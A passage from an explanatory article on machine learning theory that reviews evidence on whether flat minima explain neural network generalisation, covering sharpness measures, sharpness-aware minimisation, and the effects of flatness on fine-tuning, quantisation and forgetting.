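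*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2020), the largest early study, used a score designed to reduce this problem. It compared many proposed measures on a large set of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its "granulated" coefficient computes τ while only one training setting varies, such as the learning rate, and then averages the results over all the settings. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), sharpness was the most promising family of measures in the study.

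Granulation is only a partial fix, because the average doesn't show where a measure failed. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a measure that ranks networks accurately when the learning rate varies but at random when the batch size does. Such a measure can still get a high τ when both vary. Computing τ for each setting and then averaging lowers its score, but a measure with a τ of 0.9 for nine settings and −0.8 for the tenth still averages 0.73.

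Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that the protocol of Jiang and colleagues can obscure failures, and that a measure should hold across the whole range of experimental conditions. That is a reasonable demand if flatness is supposed to explain generalisation, because the relationship between flatness and test error should then not reverse when the batch size changes.

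### Transformers and larger datasets

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues used modern networks to test a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples without augmentation. Their main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness, averaged over sets of 256 examples and computed with and without normalising the class scores.

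The first collection was 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Other researchers had trained them from scratch on ImageNet for 300 epochs with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Lower sharpness did not reliably indicate lower test error. With normalised scores, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or stochastic depth (which skips random layers during training) from the rest, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

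Another 72 networks consisted of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which of these had the lowest error on ordinary ImageNet test images. The flatter networks did consistently worse on three altered test sets, which contained artistic renderings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs.

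The learning rate may explain this reversal. CLIP had learned features from far more data than ImageNet contains, and these features work well on unfamiliar kinds of image. A higher learning rate during fine-tuning overwrites more of them and also leads to flatter minima, so the flatter models here tend to have lost more of the useful features.

The cleanest test used 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, so no training setting could produce a misleading correlation. They did almost equally well on ordinary test examples, which left little to predict, but their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95% on a test set designed to expose shortcuts. The correlation with sharpness (τ) never exceeded 0.04. With 50 networks, chance typically produces a τ of about 0.1 in either direction, so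 0.04 is not evidence of a relationship.

### The learning rate behind the correlation

These results might have been negative because the networks were transformers, because the datasets were large, or because the networks had not fitted their training data closely enough. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers. They varied the learning rate, the augmentation, the use of mixup and the strength of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They kept only networks with a training error of at most 1% and tried 12 definitions of sharpness.

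Within groups of ResNets that shared augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated. The correlation disappeared when the groups were pooled, as in the made-up example. The pooled τ was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for the other, which differed only in normalisation. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and their pooled τ without normalisation was −0.68. Networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error.

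For both architectures, networks trained with higher learning rates tended to have lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. This is expected for λmax, given the 2/η limit. Sharpness can therefore predict test error when a high learning rate improves generalisation, as it often does for ResNets trained from scratch, but it is misleading when a high learning rate harms generalisation, as in fine-tuning CLIP.

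This also weakens the earlier positive evidence. Batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay all change the amount of gradient noise, much as the learning rate does. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that studies such as that of Jiang and colleagues vary several of these settings, but that all of them reflect essentially the same trend. If all four settings control gradient noise, agreement across them is weaker evidence than agreement across unrelated settings would be.

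*Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests why even that trend has limits. It compares a network's final sharpness with its ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Below a critical learning rate, neither changes much with the learning rate. Above it, sharpness falls in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the norm rises roughly linearly. The critical rate is about 2 divided by the highest λmax that would occur in training with infinitely small steps.

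Small weights and low sharpness have each been used to explain generalisation, but raising the learning rate lowers sharpness and makes the weights larger. *Paper Deep Dive* (2026), LMU Munich's announcement of a paper on this trade-off, reports that neither property is sufficient alone and that networks perform best when the two are balanced. If so, whether sharpness correlates positively or negatively with test error depends on which learning rates a study includes, because flatter networks would do better below the best rate and worse above it.

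### The right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues also looked for the reason in a model simple enough to solve, the diagonal linear network. It predicts a number from an input x as Σ βᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When the true coefficients are sparse (mostly zero), the solutions that fit the training data perfectly and have a small ℓ₁ norm, Σ|βᵢ|, tend to predict new data better than other perfect fits.

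To keep the algebra short, assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled. Up to a constant factor, the curvature is then vᵢ² along uᵢ and uᵢ² along vᵢ, so the trace is Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²), which changes when u doubles and v halves. An adaptive version removes this dependence by giving uᵢ noise of variance |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| and vᵢ noise of variance |vᵢ|/|uᵢ|. Each weight then contributes |uᵢvᵢ| to the average rise in loss, for instance

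vᵢ² · |uᵢ|/|vᵢ| = |uᵢvᵢ| = |βᵢ|.

Average-case sharpness is therefore proportional to Σ|βᵢ|, the quantity that predicts generalisation. With the same scaling, worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. Adaptive sharpness usually scales each weight's noise by the weight's size, which gives Σβᵢ² for the average case and the largest βᵢ² for the worst case.

These measures disagree about which of two fits is flatter:

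| Coefficients | Σ\|βᵢ\| | Σβᵢ² | Largest \|βᵢ\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The sparse fit is flatter when measured by Σ|βᵢ| and sharper when measured by the other two. Σ|βᵢ| is the better guide to test error if the true coefficients are sparse, while the largest |βᵢ| is better if all the coefficients matter about equally. No measure can be right for both kinds of data, although all three come from reasonable definitions of flatness.

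The assumption about the inputs, taken literally, allows only one perfect fit, so the formulas are only a guide when there are many. To study that case, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks with 200 coefficients, 90% of them truly zero, from different starting weights and at different learning rates. The rescaled trace closely followed Σ|βᵢ| and predicted test loss better than the ordinary trace did, though its τ was still only about 0.8. The rescaled λmax could rank the networks in the opposite order to the rescaled trace. Choosing the right measure required knowledge of both the data and the architecture, and nobody has an equivalent derivation for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

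### Regularised networks that are sharper and better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with six recipes. They repeated each recipe from the same ten sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order, so neither can explain differences between the recipes. The table gives averages, and training accuracy is test accuracy plus the reported gap. A higher Fisher–Rao norm means a sharper minimum, as does a higher relative flatness, despite its name.

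| Recipe | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay + SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 | 88.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation + SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The order is the reverse of what the flatness hypothesis predicts. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap between the rings narrowed, so a task that needs a tight boundary may also need a sharp minimum.

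Confidence is a simpler explanation for much of the CIFAR-10 result. Under cross-entropy, both measures shrink as a network becomes more confident in its predictions. The baseline networks reached a training loss of about 0.0001, or a probability of 0.9999 on the correct label. Networks trained on altered images have less opportunity to become this confident on the originals. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on test images was 0.186 for the baseline and 0.014 for augmentation with SAM, so the better networks were less overconfident.

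Despite this explanation, flatness remains a poor predictor, because measuring these networks in the usual way still gives the ranking in the table. In another experiment in the same study, ResNet-18s trained with the baseline recipe on completely random labels had a relative flatness of 47.1, measured on the original training images. By that measure, they were about 100 times flatter than the best classifier, even though they had learned nothing about the images.

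This pattern does not always hold. On TinyImageNet, augmentation raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 25.9 but test accuracy by only half a point, while SAM alone lowered the norm slightly and raised accuracy by 3.4 points. Among the unregularised CIFAR-10 networks, flatter ones had smaller generalisation gaps, but those trained with augmentation and SAM showed no such trend. The baselines are also weak compared with the 95.70% that Geiping and colleagues reached with a well-tuned ResNet-18. The study is therefore good evidence against a general rule that flatter minima generalise better, but much weaker evidence for the opposite rule.

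### New measures with strong correlations

Other researchers have responded to the failures by designing better measures. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, adapted relative flatness to the last layer of a convolutional network. If φ is the average of the features that reach this layer, kₜ the weights for class t and pₜ its predicted probability, their measure for one image is essentially

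|φ|² · Σₜ |kₜ|² pₜ(1 − pₜ).

It takes very little computation, but because it omits the terms that link different classes, it has the same flaw as the upper bound that Opazo criticised. It gives a score of 0.098 to a classifier with weights (0.5, −0.5) and about 39 to an equivalent classifier with weights (10.5, 9.5).

Taleghani and colleagues fine-tuned 84 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and seed. Their measure had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.76 with the generalisation gap. (Spearman's coefficient also runs from −1 to 1 but is usually larger than Kendall's τ.) The correlation was 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16, where the measure explained less than 1% of the variance in the gap. The VGG-16 correlation is hard to distinguish from no relationship, although they describe the result as consistent across architectures.

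Their augmentation experiment is a real case of the paradox in the made-up table. It covers 20 runs for each type of augmentation.

| Augmentation | Average gap | Average sharpness | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Crops and flips | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

Within every group, sharper networks had larger gaps. But the group trained without augmentation was the flattest and had by far the largest gap, so someone choosing between these recipes by flatness would pick the worst one.

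Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, propose a bigger change. They argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. For one layer, they divide each eigenvalue of the Hessian by the trace, so that the results pᵢ add up to 1, and compute the Rényi entropy

H_α = [1/(1 − α)] · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α.

Rényi sharpness is the negative of the Rényi entropy of the curvatures, so it is lowest when they are all equal. The parameter α controls how much weight the large curvatures get. With α = 2, curvatures of (100, 100, 100, 100) give −1.39, the same as (1, 1, 1, 1), while (97, 1, 1, 1) gives −0.06, which is much sharper. In contrast, the largest curvature (λmax) and the sum of the curvatures (the trace) are both lower for (97, 1, 1, 1) than for (100, 100, 100, 100). Rényi sharpness therefore measures how uneven the curvatures are, rather than how much the loss rises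 when the weights move. Because it depends only on their proportions, rescaling a whole layer leaves it unchanged.

Zhang, Sun and Liu tested the measure on ResNets and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They report that it correlated strongly with the generalisation gap and did better than the trace, the Fisher–Rao norm and adaptive sharpness. But they tried a range of values for α and plotted the one with the highest correlation, so they used the generalisation gaps to choose α. They also searched over the perturbation radius for some of the competing measures, but the trace has nothing to tune.

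They also give a rule for choosing α from the shape of the spectrum: below 1 if the important eigenvalues form separate clusters, above 1 otherwise. The best α was on the predicted side in 1,451 of 1,630 cases, or 89%. That is encouraging, but a fair test would fix α in advance and report the correlation for networks not used to design the rule. They varied the learning rate, optimiser and weight decay, but not the augmentation. Adaptive sharpness had failed to predict test error between groups with different augmentation, so Rényi sharpness still needs to be tested on such groups.

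### Making networks sharper on purpose

Even a strong correlation between flatness and test error does not show that flatness improves generalisation. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) looked for stronger evidence in "grokking", where a network memorises its training set and begins to generalise only much later. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. They measured relative flatness, for which higher values mean a sharper solution. It stayed high while the network was memorising and dropped steeply around the time the network began to generalise. Neural collapse, the clustering of each class's features around a single point, began earlier, during memorisation.

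They then penalised clustering while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and validation accuracy did not suffer. In other runs they rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of the relative flatness measure from the loss. With this reward throughout training, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, compared with about 78% at best. For a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were about 38% and 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose steeply and the relative flatness measure on CIFAR-10 fell from 2,210 to 1.91.

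Han and colleagues conclude that relative flatness is necessary for generalisation. This is too strong, because their networks that lacked it still reached 60% accuracy on ten classes and 38% on a hundred, far better than guessing. Mason-Williams and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 networks reached 90.8% test accuracy with a relative flatness of 4,971, where higher values mean sharper minima. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different architectures and computed the measure differently, but it is further evidence against the claim that relative flatness is necessary.

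The intervention also changes more than sharpness. The sharpness measure is large only when predictions are uncertain, whereas cross-entropy rewards certainty, so the two parts of the loss conflict. Accuracy might therefore be lower because the network was forced to stay uncertain, not because its minimum was sharp. Han and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and the difficulty of stabilising training under it. To make the calculation feasible, they used the closed-form upper bound on relative flatness. This bound changes when the classifier is rewritten in ways that leave its predictions the same, so part of the reward may have gone to such rewriting.

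Han and colleagues note that encouraging extra flatness does not substantially improve generalisation, which agrees with Harwani's results for SAM on modular addition. Extreme sharpness may well interfere with learning, but this evidence does not show that flatness is what turns memorisation into generalisation.

### The probability of the function

When flatness correlates with generalisation, it might be because flatness is a rough local sign of something else. One candidate is the probability, mentioned earlier, that random weights produce the learned function. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization for Deep Neural Networks*, call this the prior probability P(f), where f is the network's full list of answers on the training and test inputs. A function with a high P(f) occupies a large volume of weight space, which is probably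 flat on average but can contain sharp places.

A simple bound connects P(f) with test error. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every function that classifies them all correctly satisfies

test error ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

The reasoning is the same as for short descriptions, since only a few functions can have a high probability. If P(f) = e⁻¹⁰⁰, m = 500 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most (100 + 3)/500 ≈ 0.21.

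For a small network with seven binary inputs, Zhang, Reid and colleagues estimated each function's prior probability, P(f), by drawing the weights 100 million times. Among the 1,000 functions that SGD found most often, those with a higher P(f) were flatter. For image classifiers, they had to approximate P(f) with a formula for infinitely wide networks. They trained a small fully connected network and a ResNet-50 on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the number of mislabelled images to produce a wide range of test errors.

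The logarithm of P(f) correlated closely with test accuracy. Sharpness, measured with Keskar and colleagues' box, correlated less closely with it under SGD. In the fully connected network, training with Adam or Entropy-SGD (a method that seeks flat regions) removed the correlation between sharpness and test accuracy, but P(f) still correlated with accuracy. Sharpness also depended on when it was measured. One network reached zero training error at epoch 140, after which its sharpness kept falling although its predictions and P(f) stayed the same. Rescaling its layers at epoch 639 made sharpness jump, but it fell back quickly as training continued.

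These results favour P(f) for distinguishing a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorised many wrong labels. Choosing between two sensible training recipes is harder, because the differences in test error are much smaller. Andriushchenko and colleagues deliberately left mislabelled data out of their comparisons, so the two studies tested different things. Zhang, Reid and colleagues say that changing the optimiser or its settings usually has only a small effect relative to the scale of their plots. Their experiments do not establish whether P(f) could rank the 56 vision transformers or the 50 copies of BERT better than sharpness did.

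## Training methods that seek flat minima

Training methods that deliberately lower sharpness provide a more direct test of whether flatness improves generalisation than correlations do, as long as the methods change little else. The best known is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020).

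### One SAM update

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), with |ε| ≤ ρ.

The radius ρ is often 0.05. The motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound like Takeishi's, based on the highest training loss within the radius.

Finding the true maximum at every step would take too long. Over a short distance the loss rises fastest along the gradient, so SAM takes a single step of length ρ in that direction:

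ε = ρ · ∇L(w)/|∇L(w)|.

It computes the gradient at the worsened point w + ε, returns to w, and applies that gradient there:

w_new = w − η∇L(w + ε).

Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. The exact gradient of the perturbed loss has an extra term because ε depends on w. Foret and colleagues omit this term to save time, and including it made the results worse in an early experiment.

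For example, the loss ½(w₁² + 10w₂²) has curvatures of 1 and 10, and its gradient at (3, 0.4) is (3, 4), which has length 5. With ρ = 0.5, the ascent step is (0.3, 0.4) and leads to (3.3, 0.8). The loss there is 8.65, close to the maximum of about 8.81 within that radius, and the gradient is (3.3, 8). With a learning rate of 0.05, SAM uses this gradient to move the weights from (3, 0.4) to (2.835, 0), while gradient descent would move them to (2.85, 0.2).

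SAM's step is 10% longer than the ordinary gradient step along the flat direction and twice as long along the steep direction. To first order, the gradient at the perturbed point is ∇L + ρH∇L/|∇L|, which is the gradient of L + ρ|∇L|. SAM therefore penalises large gradients, much as small batches and the Fisher penalty do.

A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so an example of how SAM lowers curvature needs a loss whose curvature varies, such as a valley with loss ½h(y)x². Every point on the valley floor, x = 0, is a perfect fit, and h(y) is the curvature across the valley at position y. The slope along the valley is ½h′(y)x², which vanishes as x shrinks, so gradient descent stops wherever it reaches the floor. SAM computes the slope at a distance of about ρ from the floor, where the slope along the valley is about ½h′(y)ρ². The weights therefore keep moving towards lower curvature,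 as if the loss had an extra term ½ρ²h(y).

### The accuracy gains

Foret and colleagues tested SAM on image classifiers that other researchers had already tuned heavily. In the CIFAR experiments, they compensated for SAM's extra computation by letting the networks without SAM train for up to twice as many epochs, and reported the better result for those networks. The ImageNet rows below compare networks trained for equal numbers of epochs.

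| Network and data | Test error without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment, CIFAR-100 | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 100 epochs | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet, 400 epochs | 20.9% | 18.4% |

The 10.3% error rate on CIFAR-100 was then a record for training without additional data. The gain was much smaller for this network, which already used strong regularisation, than for the plain PyramidNet.

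On ImageNet, the benefit of SAM at equal computation depends on the length of training. ResNet-50 reached an error of 22.5% after 100 epochs with SAM and 22.3% after 200 epochs without it, which takes the same computation, so SAM gave no benefit. With twice the computation for each, the error was 21.4% with SAM and 22.3% without it. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 began to overfit between 200 and 400 epochs of ordinary training, but continued to improve slightly with SAM.

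SAM made a far larger difference when many of the labels were wrong. With 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 reached 26.2% test accuracy with SGD, 70.2% with mixup and 77.9% with SAM. SAM approximately penalises gradient size, which might help by slowing memorisation, as Jastrzębski and colleagues proposed for the Fisher penalty. This explanation doesn't require the minimum to be flat.

### Averaging weights

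Weight averaging is an older and simpler method. It keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses this average as the final network, which requires no additional gradients. According to Foret and colleagues, Izmailov and others showed in 2018 that averaging can lead to flatter minima that may also generalise better.

Averaging weights can also improve a network without finding a flatter minimum, by bringing the weights closer to the minimum they are already near. If the weights jitter around a minimum with variance v along a direction of curvature h, the jitter raises the loss by ½hv on average. The average of K independent positions has variance v/K, so this increase falls to ½hv/K.

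### Why the size of the subset matters

SAM's objective uses the whole training set, but in practice each perturbation comes from a batch or part of one. When several processors share a batch, each can compute a perturbation from its own m examples, and the processors then average the resulting gradients. Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of m, and smaller values tended to give better test accuracy. Sharpness measured on smaller subsets was also more closely related to the generalisation gap.

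*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) gives a reason why the subset size matters. It proves that full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (λmax), whereas SAM with a batch of one lowers the Hessian's trace.

In full-batch SAM, once the weights are near a minimum, the gradient gradually aligns with the direction of highest curvature. The perturbation then points in that direction too, and raises the loss by about ½ρ²λmax. With a batch of one and squared-error loss, the perturbation for training example i points along aᵢ, the gradient of the model's output on that example, and raises the example's loss by ½ρ²|aᵢ|². The average increase over all examples is ½ρ²·tr(H).

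Full-batch and single-example SAM can favour different minima. Suppose ρ = 0.05 and there are two minima, one with curvatures of (100, 1, 1) and the other with (40, 40, 40). The full-batch penalty is 0.125 at the first and 0.05 at the second, so full-batch SAM would favour the second. The single-example penalty is 0.1275 at the first and 0.15 at the second, so single-example SAM would favour the first.

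The proofs assume a very small radius ρ and learning rate η, and the drift takes on the order of 1/(ηρ²) steps. They do not cover batch sizes between one example and the full dataset, where the gradient need not align with the direction of greatest curvature. Wen, Ma and Li also note that the generalisation bound used to justify SAM involves the average rise in loss over random directions. This average depends on the trace, so the bound supports lowering the trace more than lowering λmax.

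### Is flatness the reason?

SAM finds flatter minima by the usual measures. In a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, Foret and colleagues measured a λmax of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. But Zhuang, Gong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Surrogate Gap Minimization Improves Sharpness-Aware Training* that SAM's objective can favour a sharp minimum if the loss there is low enough. Near a minimum, the perturbed loss is about L + ½ρ²λmax. With ρ = 0.05, a minimum with a loss of 0.01 and a λmax of 100 has a perturbed loss of 0.135, while one with a loss of 0.15 and a λmax of 1 has a perturbed loss of 0.151, so the objective favours the sharper one. This matters less for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, because their minima differ too little in loss to offset a difference in curvature.

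Zhuang and colleagues' own method adds a component to each update that narrows the gap between the perturbed and ordinary losses. On ImageNet, a vision transformer trained this way was 3.2 percentage points more accurate than with SAM and 5.4 points more accurate than with AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay differently. This supports the flatness explanation, but not conclusively, because the added component narrows the gap by raising the ordinary training loss, which could reduce overfitting on its own.

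*On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) provides stronger evidence against the simple version of this explanation. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 until they fitted 99% of the training images. A larger ρ lowered λmax with both small and large batches, but it raised test accuracy only with small ones. With large batches, test accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. If lower λmax caused SAM's gains, those gains should have appeared at both batch sizes.

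Large learning rates lowered λmax at every batch size, but their benefit for accuracy faded as the batch grew from 100 to 5,000. Some small-batch networks did much better on test images than large-batch networks with similar λmax. Batch normalisation improved accuracy at high learning rates even where it did not lower λmax, and too much dropout lowered both λmax and accuracy.

Kaur and colleagues measured only λmax, so their results do not rule out the trace as a predictor of generalisation. Wen, Ma and Li's theory suggests that SAM should reduce the trace more directly when batches are small, and small batches are where SAM helped. But the trace has failed as a general predictor in other experiments, and small batches also add noise, so this match is only suggestive.

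Results with other measures of sharpness are no more favourable to the flatness explanation. *Convergence of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms using Increasing Batch Size* (2024) reports results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with fixed batch sizes from 16 to 256. Worst-case adaptive sharpness ranged from 0.93 to 330, while test error stayed between 26.6% and 27.3%. On CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues' SAM networks were more accurate than their baselines but also sharper.

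A recent method separates flatness from performance in the other direction. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, choose the learning rate afresh at each step:

η = 4e^(−κL) · L/|∇L|², where κ ≥ 0 sets the damping.

In a valley with loss ½λx², this comes to 2/λ times the damping factor. The weights therefore jump to almost the same height on the opposite side, and these swings push them along the valley towards lower curvature. The method needs only one gradient per step. When Caporali and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 400 steps, λmax fell from 1,475 to 27, compared with 486 under AdamW. But the validation loss was 3.28, against 3.18 for AdamW. A larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also ended up flatter than with Adam alone, but its test perplexity was about 1% higher. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss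 per token, so lower is better.) The method reduces the loss more slowly, which may be why the models it trained did worse despite being flatter.

### Flattest networks that memorise

A problem where only some of the flattest solutions generalise provides a cleaner test of the explanation. Wen and colleagues used one in their 2023 paper on two-layer ReLU networks. As in Harwani's example, the label is the product of the first two values in a string. They trained networks on 100 strings of 30 values, using SAM with a batch of one, and measured sharpness by the trace. The table combines their theorems about the flattest solutions with their experimental results.

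| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a neuron's input. Without it, a ReLU neuron switches on for about half of all possible strings, so it cannot single out one training example. Without bias terms, the flattest networks that fit the training data therefore have small enough weights to generalise, with a mean squared error of at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, for n examples of length d.

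With a bias term, a neuron can respond to only one string, so a network can memorise the training set as in Harwani's example. Wen and colleagues proved that both the memorising network and a four-neuron network that has learned the rule can reach the lowest trace of any perfect fit. In the experiment, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but that solution generalised much worse, and its test performance deteriorated further after 4,000 epochs.

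Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network separately for each input. With a simplified version of it, a memorising network and one that has learned the rule can again both have the lowest possible trace, but this time SAM generalised almost perfectly. It still did when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first layer's weights, which stopped SAM from lowering sharpness just by enlarging those weights.

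Flatness cannot explain this last result, because the solution SAM found and the memorising one are equally flat. Something about the path SAM takes must favour the rule, but Wen and colleagues do not identify it. The networks are tiny and the data artificial, so the experiment does not show what causes SAM's gains on photographs. It does show that SAM can generalise for reasons other than flatness, and that lowering sharpness can make generalisation worse. Schliserman and colleagues' convex counterexample, which also covers SAM, is consistent with these findings.

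### When the weights change after training

Flatness has a much more direct connection with robustness to later changes in the weights. Developers often fine-tune a language model on new data or quantise it, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. If the change Δ is small and the model starts near a minimum, the loss on the original data rises by about

½ΔᵀHΔ = ½|Δ|²κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/|Δ|².

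Here κ is the curvature along the direction in which the weights move. If κ is cut to a fifth and the weights move the same distance, the rise in loss also falls to a fifth. In fine-tuning, this rise measures forgetting, which is how much worse the model has become at what it had already learned.

For quantisation, Δ is the rounding error. If the permitted values are a distance s apart, the error on each weight has a variance of about s²/12, and the loss rises by about (s²/24)·tr(H) on average. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the gaps in an evenly spaced grid about 17 times wider, so the predicted rise is about 290 times larger. Curvature that did no harm at 8 bits may therefore raise the loss substantially at 4.

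This argument assumes only that the change is small and that curvature is low in its direction. Unlike the claim that flat minima have lower test error, it does not depend on the disputed link between changing the weights and changing the data.

The objection that rewriting a network can change its sharpness without changing its predictions is also weaker here. In the earlier example with f(x) = uvx, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same predictions, but adding 0.01 to v raises the loss by 0.00005 in the first network and by 0.005 in the second. The sharper network is therefore more fragile when the change is the same size in both. If a quantisation method scales its grid to the size of the weights, adaptive sharpness is the more relevant measure.

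### Longer pretraining and fragile models

Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model on general text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) found that extending it can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower than that version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

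The saved versions came from a single run, so they were also saved at different learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model was trained on, the more the noise raised its perplexity. As pretraining got longer, perplexity after the noise fell at first and then rose.

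Their analysis of a two-layer linear network explains why. The network learns features one at a time, from large to small. Learning a feature of size σ removes an error of σ², but noise of variance γ² on each weight then disturbs that feature, which adds an error of about 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of inputs. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the added error is 0.5σ. Learning a feature of size 2 removes an error of 4 and adds 1, so the perturbed network's error falls. Learning a feature of size 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so the error rises.

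Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect as noise. A lower fine-tuning rate preserves more of the model's existing abilities but can limit what it learns. When Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each model, very long pretraining still worsened perplexity on general text for four of the six fine-tuning tasks, and worsened perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself for two.

The decline did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models might begin to decline only after more pretraining, but these experiments do not establish this.

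### Sharpness-aware pretraining

If longer pretraining makes models fragile by raising curvature, pretraining methods that keep curvature low should make them less fragile. Watts, Li and colleagues tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (May 2026). In more than 80 runs, they pretrained OLMo-style models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, then did about 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They compared a standard AdamW recipe with three ways of lowering curvature: SAM, a higher peak learning rate, and a shorter annealing period (the final phase, in which the learning rate falls).

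The two changes to the learning rate rely on the edge of stability. Annealing raises the limit on λmax, so a shorter annealing period gives curvature less time to grow.

A model can avoid forgetting by hardly learning anything new, so Watts and colleagues tried many fine-tuning learning rates and compared models with equal loss on the new data. Their five fine-tuning data sets covered code, mathematics (two sets), instructions and music.

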